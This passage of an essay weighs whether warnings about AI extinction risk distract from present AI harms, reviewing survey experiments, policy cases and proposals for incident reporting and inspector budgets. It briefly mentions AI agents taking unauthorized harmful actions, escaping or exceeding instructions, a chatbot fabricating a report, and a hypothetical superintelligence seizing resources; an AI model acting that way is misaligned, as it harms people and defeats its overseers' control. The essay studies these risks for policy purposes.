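The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, testing each one at the usual 5% level would produce three or four apparent effects by chance.

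Only the drop of 0.42 supports the distraction argument, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi write in their title and introduction that these narratives "do not distract", but their results section concludes only that there is no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to say that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, because reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, and the participants were volunteers from a survey site in two countries. Participants could also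 rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose between them.

The researchers also decided what everyone read, so their experiment couldn't detect what readers miss when a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about a wrongful arrest. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a better summary than the title.

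A second study casts doubt on the idea that extinction has captured the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They say that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises when messages mention closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The study predates the warnings of September 2026. The Nation has since quoted the data scientist David Shor as saying that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Both findings may be true, since people often believe in a danger without acting on it.

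### Budgets and laws

Legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff, even if individual readers may be able to worry about present and future harms at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, turns public debate toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet, and these effects distract from present harms.

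Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings about future AI brought in investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people. Even if the warnings had brought in money, some of it could have gone toward fixing present problems. Uuk, a co-author, isn't neutral, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause in AI training, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

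Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and argue that the idea already influences policy. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in a 2023 speech. The Center for AI Safety, which published that warning, helped draft California's SB 1047. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable.

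These examples show that concern about the future reached lawmakers, but not that it crowded out work on present harms. To show that, someone would have to identify a measure against present harms that failed, or that nobody wrote, because lawmakers were busy with future risks. SB 1047 took up legislators' time, but it didn't become law in place of another measure.

At least one case also casts doubt on the concern in Nature that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation. Phillips reports in Jacobin that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict new safety regime. Fear of the future led them to propose far more regulation, though a research pause wouldn't by itself help people being harmed by existing software.

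Comparing similar agencies could provide better evidence. Suppose one country's regulator takes on catastrophic AI risks in 2027 and a neighboring country's doesn't. If the first then closes fewer discrimination cases while the second closes as many as before, the new duties are probably the cause. If both close fewer, the cause is probably something else. Without such a comparison, crowding out in budgets and laws remains at the lowest status level, meaning that people have argued for it.

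### Treating present harms as minor

Some people who fear extinction make the opposite mistake of thinking that present harms can wait. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, recalls a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI ethics, were not "existentially serious". That is correct if it means that a biased hiring program won't cause human extinction, but it isn't a reason to delay helping the people the program rejects.

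The view that extinction deserves special attention has a sound basis. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle Challenger fail, and seven people died. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Dismissing the danger therefore requires much stronger evidence than continuing to study it.

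But a danger can deserve study without getting all the funding, and Price himself wants governments to deal with both kinds of risk. Suppose that spending $1 million on safer hospital software would prevent 20 deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the same money would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 400 million. Nobody can measure such a small change, and the money might even raise the risk, for example by paying for research that helps a company build a more dangerous model.

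Price considers the related objection that, if tiny probabilities count, a big enough imagined disaster could justify forbidding almost anything. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer about the size of the danger, but it doesn't show that a particular project would reduce the danger by much.

Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present harms may also help with later ones. A regulator that has learned to get a company's records on a biased hiring program will be better prepared to demand the logs of an AI agent that attacked somebody.

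### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh goes further and denies that present harms and existential risks are separate subjects. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent system seizes the resources it needs for some goal. An accumulative one develops through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

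Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals have hijacked household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse, distrustful citizens resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, all without any AI system planning this or taking power.

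An obvious objection is that civilizations have collapsed before and people have recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent. She also doesn't explain how to tell when accumulated damage has become critical, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against her hypothesis. Like the hypothesis that AI poses a decisive risk, hers rests on argument.

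Marcetic's distinction removes one source of conflict. The false report about the Chinese ship was an ordinary present harm, a chatbot making something up, but it could have contributed to a war between nuclear powers, so people who worry about extinction have as much reason to care about it as she does.

In other cases, the distinction only shifts the disagreement to which social risks have existential implications, since Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all of them do. A family that loses its benefits because of a software error has suffered a serious injustice, even if a million such errors would never bring down a civilization. If present harms mattered only as steps toward catastrophe, that family's loss would count for no more than it does in Hinton's remark.

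The two kinds of catastrophe also call for different protections. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI for the decisive kind, and many separate bodies watching different parts of society for the accumulative kind. She thinks governments can combine the two approaches, but they would still have to divide money between them. Someone who expects a takeover within five years will want most of the money to go to central control.

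### Incident reports and inspectors

Incident reporting serves both concerns. A law could require an incident report whenever an AI system contributes to a serious injury, leads officials to act on false information, or takes a harmful action that its operator didn't authorize. The first condition would cover a death involving a chatbot, the second would cover the report on the Chinese ship, and the third would cover the attack on Hugging Face.

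Officials could use the same records to see which products keep hurting people and whether a repair worked. Researchers studying loss of control could use them to count how often agents exceed their instructions. If companies also reported how much they used the agents, researchers could calculate the rate, which Krueger's three incidents don't provide. Kasirzadeh wants monitoring that also tracks how incidents combine across different parts of society.

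The two groups would still need to agree on what companies must report. The rule would have to cover both injuries and unauthorized actions, because an agent can escape without hurting anyone and software can do harm by following its instructions. Including both in one system costs much less than building two.

Inspecting for future risks can reduce enforcement against present harms even if nobody becomes less concerned about those harms, because inspectors have limited time. Suppose an agency has 20 inspectors, and each resolves 15 complaints a year about software that wrongly denies people jobs or benefits. Together they resolve 300. If the agency sends six of them to inspect AI laboratories, the other 14 resolve 210, and 90 fewer people get an answer that year.

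A fee on the largest AI developers could pay for more inspectors, but the agency would still have to decide where to send them. For that, it needs to know what one more inspector would achieve in each place, which will help more than comparing the total size of present and future harms. The first inspector at a laboratory may discover far more than the seventh.

Even then, the agency can count the complaints it resolves but not the disasters it prevents, so it will tend to neglect the laboratories if legislators judge it by its yearly results. After a frightening incident, it may neglect the complaints instead.
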